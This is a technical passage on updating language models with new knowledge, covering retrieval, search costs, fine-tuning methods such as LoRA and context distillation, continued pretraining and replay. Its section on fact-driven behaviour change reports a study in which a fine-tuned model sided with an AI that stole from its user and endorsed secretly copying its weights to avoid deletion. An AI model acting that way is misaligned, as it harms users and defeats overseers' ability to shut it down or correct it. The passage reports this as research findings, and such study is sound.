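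Luna's answer may have come from its weights, but the claim also suggested the old name, the query repeated it, and the article supported it. To separate these influences, Walters and colleagues took 50 claims that a footballer or basketball player was still at a former club. They tested three models with no evidence, with a list of search results, and with the player's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The figures show how often each model accepted the outdated claim.

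| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

In all 14 of its failures, Gemma could have opened the page containing the evidence but didn't. It made no mistakes once the page was in the prompt. Qwen's errors are harder to explain because it accepted the old club eight times with the right page in the prompt, but only once with no evidence. A strong association in its weights therefore can't be the whole reason.

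Walters and colleagues also estimated how strongly each layer of these models favoured a player's old and new clubs as the model named the player's club. When Qwen answered wrongly, some of the upper layers favoured the new club before the old one overtook it near the top, so the page had some influence but not enough to correct the answer. These prompts also stated the old club as a fact, so the conflict could be between two pieces of text as much as between the text and the weights.

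Models seem to give fewer outdated answers when they open a page instead of relying on search snippets. Across seven model configurations, 6.4% of answers based on snippets alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For sports questions, the five open models, in six configurations, gave outdated answers 20.2% of the time from snippets alone and 2.1% of the time when they cited an opened page. The snippets contained the old club for about 70% of the sports questions, and the new club for about as many. The models may have opened pages more often for easier questions, but the experiment with the page in the prompt suggests that reading the page itself helps, at least for the stronger models.

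### The same model with and without search

The same study includes a controlled comparison using 225 changes to facts, drawn from sources such as company filings, drug labels and sports transfers. All the changes happened after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff stated for any of the models (Luna's). Each model judged claims containing the old or the new value, first from its weights alone and then with search. For a given fact, every model received the same ten search results.

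| Model | Without search | With search | Correct answers, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6% | 89.6% | 184 and 387 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6% | 93.8% | 104 and 361 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0% | 93.1% | 128 and 394 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.7% | 77.2% | 118 and 271 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 85.4% | 129 and 303 |

Guessing would get about half of these claims right, so without search the models had almost no information about the changes. The percentages leave out cases in which a model responded that it couldn't verify the claim, which happened much more often without search. They therefore understate the benefit of search, which is clearer from the counts of correct answers. However, the researchers made sure that the right page was always among the ten results, adding it to 62 of the 223 lists, whereas a real search may miss it.

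Retrieval therefore works very well for a changed fact stated plainly on a page the system can find. It should also work for a new word with a short definition. The improvement is smaller when the answer needs several steps. With search, GPT-5.4's accuracy on Hu and colleagues' questions rose from 48.6% to 70.1%.

### The cost of a search

In Kale's test, OpenAI and Anthropic charged $10 per 1,000 searches, which came to 0.9–1.5 cents per question. On questions about older facts, the fees came to 2–3 cents for each wrong answer that search corrected.

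The search fee doesn't cover the text the model reads. Walters and colleagues let their models open pages in pieces of up to 40,000 characters (about 11,000 tokens). At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, reading a piece of that size costs about 3.3 cents, more than three times the fee for the search that found it. Each page the model opens adds to the cost, and text it carries into later steps may be charged for again.

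Search can make a short question much more expensive to answer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested three models on looking up entries in a table of shipping rules. Search raised accuracy by 25 points on average. GPT-5.4 Mini gained the most and cost 45 times as much as without search, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 5.6 points and cost 538 times as much. Storing results for reuse lowers these costs, but the stored results can go out of date.

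### Pages that presuppose missing ideas

On the same shipping rules, search made almost no difference to multiple-choice scores, which changed by an average of −0.3 points. The study's explanation is that these questions depend more on reasoning about the options than on finding a fact. Even when given only the right documents, Hu and colleagues' models answered just 64–71% of the questions correctly. Some of the errors came from misreading tables or combining facts wrongly. These errors show that having the right text isn't always enough, but they don't show that the models lacked a concept.

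A missing concept could cause trouble before the model reads anything, because the model writes its search query using the concepts it already has. In the earlier example of a company that built a voice system from an employee's calls, an assistant that treats the system as a recording will probably search for rules about recordings. It may find many current and accurate rules but miss a new one about synthetic voices, and nothing in the results would indicate that the query was wrong.

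If the model finds the right page, it can look up unfamiliar terms one at a time. A model from 2007 that reads about a hard fork could search for "blockchain", then for the unfamiliar terms in that explanation. This may work for a short chain of ideas, but a long one leaves the model with something like a textbook in its context window. The sceptics' argument that understanding must be in the weights then applies to fetched text just as it does to pasted text.

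Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but the staged procedure for diagnosing conceptual gaps could be used with small changes. A tester could collect questions about a concept that emerged after the model's cutoff and give the model the page a good search would find. In a second condition, the tester would add explanations of every earlier idea the page relies on. A newer model, trained on text about the concept, would get only the original page. If the explanations bring the older model up to the newer one's level, the retrieval system should fetch background material as well as answers. If they don't help and the newer model does well, better search is unlikely to close the gap, and the developer has a reason to try further training.

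## Fine-tuning a finished model on new documents

When better search isn't enough, a developer can train the model on the new documents. Ideally, the developer would return to the pretrained model, train it on the new text and then repeat the post-training that turns it into an assistant. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) consider this infeasible because post-training is so complex and expensive. The developer can instead fine-tune the finished assistant, which can teach it new facts but may undo some of its post-training.

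### What plain training damages

Padmanabhan and colleagues trained four models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on 5,000 invented news articles about changes to things the models already knew, and tested them on 500 four-option questions about the changes. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B answered 15% correctly, which is worse than guessing, presumably because the options included outdated answers. Ordinary next-token training raised this to 41%, but the model's score on a maths test fell from 50% to 24%, and its score for following instructions from 81% to 66%.

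Fine-tuning mainly damaged skills that came from post-training. Across seven tests, the more post-training had improved a score, the more fine-tuning lowered it, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three of the four models. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained state. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, fits this conclusion less well, with a correlation of 0.56. Post-training had lowered its scores on two tests of reasoning and knowledge, and fine-tuning on the news restored most of the loss on one but lowered the other further.

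### Turning documents into training material

An article may state a fact only once, and training on the bare text often has little effect on what a model can answer. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) reports that such training only marginally improved results on questions that combine several facts about events of 2024. Developers therefore often expand the documents before training. A language model could turn the news of Enrique Lores's appointment at PayPal into paraphrases, such as "Enrique Lores has led PayPal since March 2026", and questions, such as "Who ran PayPal in April 2026?" Keeping the date in these is useful because the new fact will eventually go out of date too.

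Paraphrasing doesn't always help. When Padmanabhan and colleagues had each of four models reword the news articles before training on them, two models learned more and two learned less.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce questions on a large scale. A language model writes five questions about a passage, with answers, then five more after seeing the first five, so that the second batch is harder and covers new ground. The researchers discard these answers and have the model they want to train answer each question with the passage in its context window. They then train the model on its own answers. Because these are in the model's usual style, training on them should change that style less than training on the discarded answers would.

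In one test, training on more questions per passage improved a model's score. With 20 questions, the model reached 51% of the score it got when reading the passage directly, and with 100 it reached 65%. Training on 100 questions took more than ten minutes per passage.

### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes fine-tuning cheaper by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA uses

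$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

where A has r rows and as many columns as W, B has as many rows as W and r columns, and α sets the strength of the addition. The number r is the rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A and B have 16 × 4,096 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original number.

A condenses the 4,096 numbers entering the matrix to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The update can therefore affect the output in only 16 independent directions. Training needs much less memory because the software keeps gradients and other working values only for the weights it is changing. The developer can store A and B as a small file, called an adapter, and load or remove it without altering the original model.

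LoRA doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. On the invented news, it preserved more of Qwen2.5-7B's old skills than plain training did, but taught the model fewer new facts. Plain training with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller, had about the same effect. But with LoRA, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B learned as many facts as with plain training and lost about 1 point in maths instead of 13.

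### Context distillation

In context distillation, a model learns to answer without a document as it would have answered with it. The developer makes two copies of the model. One, the teacher, has the document in its context window and stays frozen. The other, the student, doesn't have the document, and training adjusts its weights until its predictions resemble the teacher's. The difference between two sets of predictions P and Q is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

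$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

which adds up over every possible next token w and is zero when P and Q are identical.

Earlier versions needed generated questions or continuations to compare the two copies on. Padmanabhan and colleagues' method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), uses the document's own sentences. It picks five sentences from each document. The teacher predicts each one after reading everything before it, while the student predicts it with no earlier text. With I for the chosen positions and s_i for the sentence at position i, the loss is

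$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(s_i)\big)$$

Suppose an article about Lores's appointment later contains the sentence "At PayPal, the new chief executive, Enrique Lores, thanked the staff." With the start of the article in its context, the teacher might give "Enrique" a probability of 90%, while the student gives it 1%. If we treat all other tokens as a single outcome, the divergence is about 5.5 bits, so training strongly pushes the student towards the new name. At "staff", the two copies probably make similar predictions, so there is almost no push. Next-token training would also push the model towards "staff" if it had given "team" a higher probability, and many such pushes could gradually make an assistant write like a newspaper.

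Padmanabhan and colleagues compared DiSC with plain fine-tuning, several variants of it and an older form of context distillation that generates continuations. For the main comparison, they tried ten learning rates and kept the version that learned the most while losing no more than about 5 points each in instruction following, maths and programming. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B on the invented news:

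| Training | New facts | Instructions | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Plain, tuned for new facts only | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| LoRA, at the same learning rate | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Plain, limited forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Older context distillation, limited forgetting | 32.1 | 79.4 | 49.2 | 82.3 |
| DiSC, limited forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

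All four models scored 4 to 11 points higher on the news with DiSC than with plain training with limited forgetting. DiSC also came first on a set of biomedical documents, though for two models it led by only about 1 point, or two or three of the 209 questions.

It is less clear why DiSC forgets less. It may be because DiSC keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones, but the evidence for this is mixed. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured how far different fine-tuned models had moved from the original. Models that had moved further tended to forget more after training on the news but, in three of four comparisons, less after training on the biomedical documents. Each comparison had only six data points, so neither pattern is strong evidence.

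DiSC is still far from a complete solution. The trained models answered only 37–45% of the questions about the news correctly. The method also depends on the teacher making better predictions when the new text is in its context window. If a model can't use a new concept even when the context explains it, the teacher's predictions won't improve, and the student can't learn the concept from them. Context distillation therefore suits missing facts better than conceptual gaps.

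### Doc-to-LoRA

Ordinary context distillation requires a new training run for each document. Doc-to-LoRA avoids this by training a second network, with 309 million weights, to read a document and produce a LoRA adapter for it directly. With c for the document, x for a question, y for the answer, θ for the model's frozen weights and H_φ(c) for the adapter, the second network learns weights φ that minimise

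$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x,c)\,\|\,p_{\theta+H_\phi(c)}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This method also uses context distillation, but training changes the second network instead of the student. Charakorn and colleagues trained that network on about 3.2 million passages and their questions. For a long document, it produces a rank-8 adapter for each chunk, and the software joins these adapters into one of higher rank.

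With an adapter for a short passage, Google's Gemma 2 2B reached 82.5% of the score it got when reading the passage. Producing the adapter took less than a second. To answer a question about a text of 128,000 tokens, the model needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory when reading the text, but less than 0.05 gigabytes with an adapter. On realistic long documents, its scores with an adapter ranged from about 48% to 86% of its scores when reading as much of the text as would fit.

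An adapter can also interfere with unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues generated one from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked Gemma general reading-test questions without their passages. Gemma scored 0.10 with the adapter and 0.20 with the sentence in its prompt instead. They suspect this happened because the second network was trained only on questions about the document.

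*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) tested the method for MidBrain, which makes memory software for AI agents. With one document, Gemma scored 0.755 using an adapter and 0.882 using the text. On questions it could answer from the text but got wrong with the adapter, 46% of its answers were correct answers to other questions about the same passage. It had apparently learned the names and dates but mixed up what they referred to.

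Adding adapters for several separate documents was much worse. With one relevant document and fifteen irrelevant ones, Gemma scored 0.111 even when Derehag kept the irrelevant adapters only in the first eight layers. *Latent Merger* (2026) proposes a learned rule for merging such adapters. A simpler option is to combine the texts before producing an adapter. Derehag did this with each user's stored memory and left details of past conversations as text. Accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 39.0% for text alone, but the saving in tokens was modest.

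### Repeating a fact and reasoning with it

A model that repeats a new fact correctly may still fail to use it. Suppose training teaches a model that a woman has become a citizen of Japan. The model can name her new country, but when asked for the head of state of her country of citizenship, it may name the head of state of her old country. Researchers call this failure the two-hop curse. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) studied it in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

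After training, the models answered only 30% of the two-step questions correctly, although they recalled 97–100% of the new facts and already knew 86–91% of the facts needed for the second step. Before training, when the same questions depended on facts the models already knew, they answered 51–54% correctly. Adding practice questions written by another language model barely helped, and scores were 27–34%. They raised scores only on questions whose answers were already in the practice text, so a developer who tests an update with questions like those used in training will overestimate what the model has learned.

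Shi traced the failure to where the new fact enters the calculation. To answer the second step, the middle layers need a representation of Japan at the words "the country she is a citizen of". Plain training mostly changes the layers near the top, where the model produces the word "Japan", and by then it is too late to look up Japan's head of state. When Shi copied the model's own representation of the new country into the middle layers, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions roughly doubled to about 55%.

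Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the representation of "the country she is a citizen of" towards that of "Japan". This raised two-step accuracy to 62–71%, higher than for facts the models had learned in their original training. The experiments mostly trained one small set of changes at a time, so they don't show how well this works for thousands of new facts. The models also answered without writing out their reasoning. A model that first writes "she is a citizen of Japan" has the country in its context window and can use it there for the second step.

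### False statements

Learning new facts can make a model give wrong answers to questions it previously got right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't. They tested it on other questions it could answer before this training. Accuracy first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they trained it only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

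The main cause of forgetting seems to be interference between similar names. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When Kaplan and colleagues used random identifiers instead of names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This suggests that the problem was not simply a lack of capacity. News is full of ordinary names, so training on it probably carries a real risk of interference.

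Kaplan and colleagues got the best results from self-distillation, which penalizes the model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier snapshot. The model learned almost as many new facts, and its accuracy on old ones stayed at 91%, compared with at most 84% for LoRA. Padmanabhan and colleagues had earlier found a similar penalty unreliable. Their study applied the penalty less strongly, trained on whole documents and measured skills instead of known facts, and any of these could explain the difference.

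Entirely new subjects may be especially risky. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that false statements increase markedly when all the training examples of some kind of knowledge are new to the model, even if there are few of them. A model can also apply a new fact where it doesn't belong. According to *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), the probability that the model gave to a text's key word before training predicts how much this happens, so a developer could use it to identify risky documents in advance. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) recommends limiting fine-tuning to facts the model already knows, which would rule out fine-tuning as a way to update an assistant.

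### When a new fact changes conduct

Documents that contain no instructions can still change how a model behaves. In *Learning New Facts Can Change LLM Behaviour*, Juggins (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 6,903 generated documents about one invented event. In the documents, a group called the Machine Cognition Consortium concludes in 2027 that some advanced AI agents are moral persons, whose interests others must take into account. On most tests of belief, the trained model treated this as true.

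Juggins then asked 50 questions about an AI system that had stolen bitcoin from its user after doing degrading, unpaid work. The original model almost never sided with the AI, while the trained model did in 38% of its answers. Adding a summary of the invented report to the original model's prompt had an even larger effect.

In a separate test, another AI model held long conversations with the trained and original models in seven scenarios. In an interview about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person, although the invented report covered only certain systems from 2027. In one conversation, it also endorsed secretly copying its weights to another server to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, including one where it faced shutdown, the trained model behaved much like the original. In the remaining scenario, it invented tool calls, which probably had little to do with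 its new belief.

The change in behaviour seemed to depend on cues. When a user asked the trained model about deleting an annoying language model, its answer contained no objection. Once the user described the language model to be deleted as a "long-horizon agent", a phrase from the training documents, the trained model's answers began to include the question of whether deletion might be like ending a person's life.

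Anthropic has found that models retain facts taught through generated documents when challenged and during long reasoning, but often abandon facts given only in a prompt. This is compatible with Juggins's bitcoin questions, where the prompt had the stronger effect, because a fact in the prompt is always in the model's context, while the model may need a cue to recall a trained one. But Juggins's model also wavered when challenged, sometimes admitting that it had made up the Consortium and then insisting that it existed.

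The experiment used one fact, one model and at most five conversations per scenario. It also had no comparison model trained on a similar number of neutral documents, so some of the changes may come from fine-tuning in general. Still, a developer who updates an assistant with news about AI, war or medicine can't assume that only its factual answers will change.

### Checks before release

A developer should run the same tests on the old and the updated model, including questions that resemble neither the training documents nor the generated questions.

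| What to check | What to include | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | Reworded and two-step questions, with and without written reasoning | The old model, with the document in its prompt |
| Old knowledge | Facts about similar names and subjects | The old model |
| Old abilities | Instructions, maths, programming and tool use | The old model |
| Refusals | Dangerous requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | The old model |
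| General conduct | Long conversations, with and without cues from the documents | The old model, and one trained on neutral documents |

Post-training also teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, so the damage to instruction following is a reason to expect some loss of these refusals too. Neither Padmanabhan and colleagues nor Juggins tested whether their models still refused such requests. An updated model may also decline to give a new fact it has learned if post-training taught it to refuse questions about events after its original cutoff.

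These tests need enough examples to detect rare failures. Suppose the old model complies with 1% of dangerous requests and the updated one with 3%. In a test of 100 requests, the old model would comply with about one and the updated one with about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 requests, the expected numbers are 20 and 60, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. If the update fails a check and the developer used LoRA, removing the adapter restores the old model exactly.

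## Continuing pretraining on recent text

Fine-tuning suits a few thousand documents. To update a model on a year or more of events in general, a developer can resume pretraining on newer text, usually from the base model, the version before post-training. The model then has far more text to learn from than in fine-tuning, but training can also overwrite more of what it already knows.

### Why new text overwrites old abilities

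A language model uses the same weights to make predictions about French grammar, Python and prime ministers, rather than storing each fact separately. A training step on new text changes the weights to lower the loss on that text, without accounting for the effect on other predictions. Chen and colleagues call it a collision when an update overwrites something that old knowledge still depends on.

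Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new text, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and g_old the same for the old text. With a learning rate of η, one step moves the weights by −η g_new. For a small step, the loss on the old text therefore changes by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the old loss falls too. For example, this year's news still trains a model on English grammar. If they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises.

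Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, demonstrated an extreme case of forgetting. They trained a tiny model (2 million weights) first to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to add numbers and keep only the last three digits of the sum. As it learned each task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

A lower learning rate reduces forgetting, but the model needs more steps to learn the same amount. In Marek and colleagues' experiments with models trained on English and then Spanish, halving an already low rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed and brought little further benefit.

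Limited capacity can also cause forgetting. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2–4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold at most 3 megabytes. After they pretrained a model of this size on 17,000 tokens per weight, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight had enough capacity for both languages.

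### Replay

The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old text with the new. If the old text counts λ times as much as the new in each step, the change in the old loss becomes

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\left(g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}+\lambda\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2\right)$$

The second term always pushes the loss on old data down, and it grows as the model drifts away from what it learned earlier. With replay, the tiny model learned all four tasks without forgetting any.

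To get the old examples in that experiment, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before each new task and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. This also works with a real assistant, which helps developers who don't have the original training text. Given only the marker that opens a document, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B Instruct produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of an essay on Cinderella. The researchers then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on the generated text. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on tests of science and general knowledge.

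In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested how much replay a model needs over many updates. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on web pages crawled in May 2013, then updated it with each of 113 later crawls, up to July 2024. The table gives the updated model's average perplexity relative to a model trained once on all the months together. Some figures are negative because the model trained once had read only half as many tokens.

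| Training method | On older months | On the current month |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | +8.5% | −1.1% |
| Half old text, with a learning rate that falls over the years | −0.2% | +1.6% |
| Equal shares from every month so far | +0.1% | +4.5% |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% |

Giving each month an equal share of the training text works poorly in the long run because by the hundredth month only 1% of the text is new. Training on half old and half new text did about as well as periodic retraining when tested on older months, and better on current ones. It took 440 billion tokens, including the initial training, while the seven retrained models took 1.16 trillion, 2.6 times as many.

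The best amount of replay depends on the subject. Replay improved predictions of mathematical answers and of the documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library, but made predictions worse for PyTorch, a newer library, since much of the replayed text predated it. The choice of old text could matter too. *When to Review* (2026) argues that picking old examples at random wastes training on ones the model remembers well. It proposes scheduling examples like flashcards, so that those the model is close to forgetting come up more often.

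### Putting dates on the text

When facts change, replay trains the model on the outdated answers in the old text. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022) dealt with this in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* by adding the year of publication to each training example. The year removes the conflict between sentences such as "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers", which would otherwise make the model divide its probability between the two teams.

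"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" further trained two versions of T5, a Google model with about 770 million weights, to fill in missing names and dates in news from 2010 to 2018. Only one version was given the year of each article. The other tended to give the most newsworthy answer whatever the year. Asked who led the British government in 2011, it answered Theresa May, while the version trained with years correctly answered David Cameron.

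Dhingra and colleagues then updated both versions with news from 2019. Training on the 2019 news alone made them forget earlier facts. With half new and half old text, the dated version needed only 10,000 more steps to match a dated model trained for 300,000 steps on all the years together. The claim that an update takes 30 times fewer steps than retraining comes from this comparison. But the 300,000-step model also started from the public T5 model, so the comparison leaves out T5's own pretraining. The undated version learned the 2019 news too, but lost more of the earlier facts.

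### Six models updated to 2025

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant recent test, in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They updated six base models from the OLMo2, Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google) families, each with 1 to 8 billion weights. All the training text came from web crawls made between each model's cutoff and June 2025. The cutoff was August 2024 for Gemma and December 2023 for the others. A quality filter scored each page by how educational it was. A stricter selection based on these scores contained 6 billion tokens, and a broader one contained 40 billion.

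The researchers tested the models on Daily Oracle, the benchmark of questions generated from daily news. Their main measure was Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. It runs from 0 to 1 and penalises favouring one answer over the others. If half the correct answers are yes, a model that always says yes has an accuracy of 0.5 but a Macro-F1 of 0.33.

| Model | Pretraining tokens per weight | Change in Macro-F1 on later events | Later true/false questions: wrong to right | Right to wrong |
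|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | 25.3% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 16.0% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | 10.7% | 11.8% |

Five of the six models improved on events after their cutoffs, and the average change was +0.043. Five also improved on events before their cutoffs, and the average change across all six was +0.027. Average accuracy on thirteen general tests, covering areas such as science and common sense, stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model.

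More text of lower quality added little. For Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, the 6 billion selected tokens worked as well as the 40 billion broader ones. OLMo2-1B scored 0.49 with the smaller set and 0.51 with the larger. Training Gemma on the smaller set seven times worked no better than training on it once.

These results may slightly overstate the improvement because Öncel and colleagues tried two to nine learning rates per model and reported the best result. However, they did no such search for three Qwen3 models, which also improved on later events, by 0.03 to 0.05.

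### Whether the models learned the news

Much of the improvement probably didn't come from learning about the events in the questions. Öncel and colleagues wrote another set of questions about pages published after the last training crawl, so the models couldn't have read the answers. The models still improved by an average of 0.028, about two thirds of their gain on the main set. They also improved by similar amounts whether or not the article behind a question was in the training text. The researchers take this as a sign that the models hadn't simply memorised pages. But if the models had improved mainly by learning facts, they should have improved most on questions about articles they had just read.

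A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers updated Llama 3.2 3B in three rounds, each with six months of text. The first round, which used text from the first half of 2024, raised the model's score on events from the first half of 2025 from 0.507 to 0.566. The second raised it to 0.576, and the third, the only one with text from 2025, to 0.589. About 84% of the improvement therefore came before the model was trained on any text from 2025.

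The newer text may have given the models better background, such as which politicians and companies were in the news, which helped them guess what happened next. That would be useful in itself. Or the models may have become less inclined to favour one answer, which would fit Gemma's results on later true/false questions, where Macro-F1 rose by 0.11 but accuracy by only 0.04. Either change could raise scores without the model learning a particular fact, so a developer who needs a model to know particular facts should test it on them separately.

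### Whether the models forgot anything

Öncel and colleagues conclude that updating caused no catastrophic forgetting, though they describe this as a net result. The averages support them, but an average can stay level while a model loses some facts and gains others. OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% of later true/false questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%. The researchers estimate that, across 191 trained versions of the models, about 0.6 correct answers were lost for each one gained.

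Some of these changes must be guesses that happened to come out differently. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that two random answerers would show 25% "forgetting" on yes/no questions. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, the share that goes from right to wrong by chance is

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1}$$

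where a is its accuracy. OLMo2-7B's accuracy on later true/false questions was 0.54 before the update and 0.63 after it, which gives 0.46 × 0.37, or about 17%. Chance alone could therefore explain all of the 13.1%. It would also explain 17 of the 25.3 points gained, leaving about 8 points of real improvement.

The model may still have forgotten something. The formula assumes that guesses before and after the update are independent, but a model that leans towards yes may guess the same way both times. Guessing would then explain fewer of the changes, and real forgetting would explain more. The published figures are also inconsistent. The changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong imply that OLMo2-7B's accuracy on earlier true/false questions rose by 16.7 points, but the reported accuracy rose by only 7.

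Scores also fell on some of the general tests. OLMo2-7B dropped from 0.64 to 0.58 on a test of common sense and from 0.92 to 0.88 on basic arithmetic, but its average barely changed because it improved on other tests. These drops are not severe, but the second would matter to a customer who uses the model for arithmetic.

### Overlapping crawls and heavily trained models

The training text in this study contained a lot of unintentional replay. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new, and the rest had appeared in earlier crawls, though their contents might have changed since. Öncel and colleagues think this replay is the main reason the models did better on older events. They also argue that it is realistic, since developers update models from crawls like these, and earlier work found that removing pages repeated across crawls lowered data quality.

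It is less clear that overlap alone is enough. Li and colleagues also kept pages that recurred from month to month, and their models still forgot older crawls without deliberate replay. However, their data spanned ten years rather than eighteen months, and they tested how well the models predicted whole pages, including outdated formatting. Models without replay remained competitive at predicting names in Wikipedia passages. Models probably retain facts that people still write about much better than they retain the style of old web pages.

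A developer who updates a model from a news feed or a company's internal documents gets little of this accidental replay, so it is safer to add old text deliberately. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained models on invented news articles, which did not overlap with older text, one model's maths score fell by half, although their models were already finished assistants.

The models trained on the most text for their size generally gained the least. This fits Marek and colleagues' finding about capacity, and *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) also reports worse forgetting in heavily trained models. But the correlation in Öncel and colleagues' study is only −0.63, which could be due to chance with six models, and Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit the pattern. It already had the highest scores before the update, so it may have had less room to improve.

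### What survives post-training

An updated base model still needs post-training. Öncel and colleagues applied the same public post-training recipe to the original and updated versions of OLMo2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. As is usual, the recipe trains the model first on example answers and then on comparisons between answers.

OLMo2-7B kept part of its gain. After the first stage, it answered 57% of later true/false questions correctly with the update and 52% without it. After the second stage, accuracy rose to 59% with the update and stayed at 52% without it.

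Llama 3.1 8B's results were mixed. After the first stage, an update at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ had raised its accuracy on later multiple-choice questions from 38% to 42%. On true/false questions, accuracy stayed at 53% and Macro-F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.43. With an update at 10⁻⁵, accuracy was 47% on multiple-choice questions and 55% on true/false questions. Before post-training, scores at the two rates had differed by only a point or two, so a developer who tests only the base model may choose the wrong rate. The second stage slightly lowered the updated Llama's overall score.

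### The cost of an update

A common estimate of the computation needed for training is

$$C\approx6ND$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to change the weights. Updating a model with 8 billion weights on 6 billion tokens therefore takes

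$$6\times(8\times10^9)\times(6\times10^9)\approx2.9\times10^{20}$$

operations. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 8B, takes about 7.2 × 10²³, which is 2,500 times as much.

The saving is so large because the update uses 2,500 times less text. Li and colleagues' figure of 2.6 is much smaller because it includes the initial training and 113 updates, and compares them with seven models that took fairly little compute to train.

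The estimate also leaves out the extra attempts a developer may need to find a good learning rate, and any replay of old text, which doubles D if the amounts of old and new text are equal. With four attempts and half replay, the update would take about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, still about 300 times less than pretraining. Collecting and filtering the text, repeating the post-training and testing the result add further work, which doesn't necessarily shrink when the update is small.

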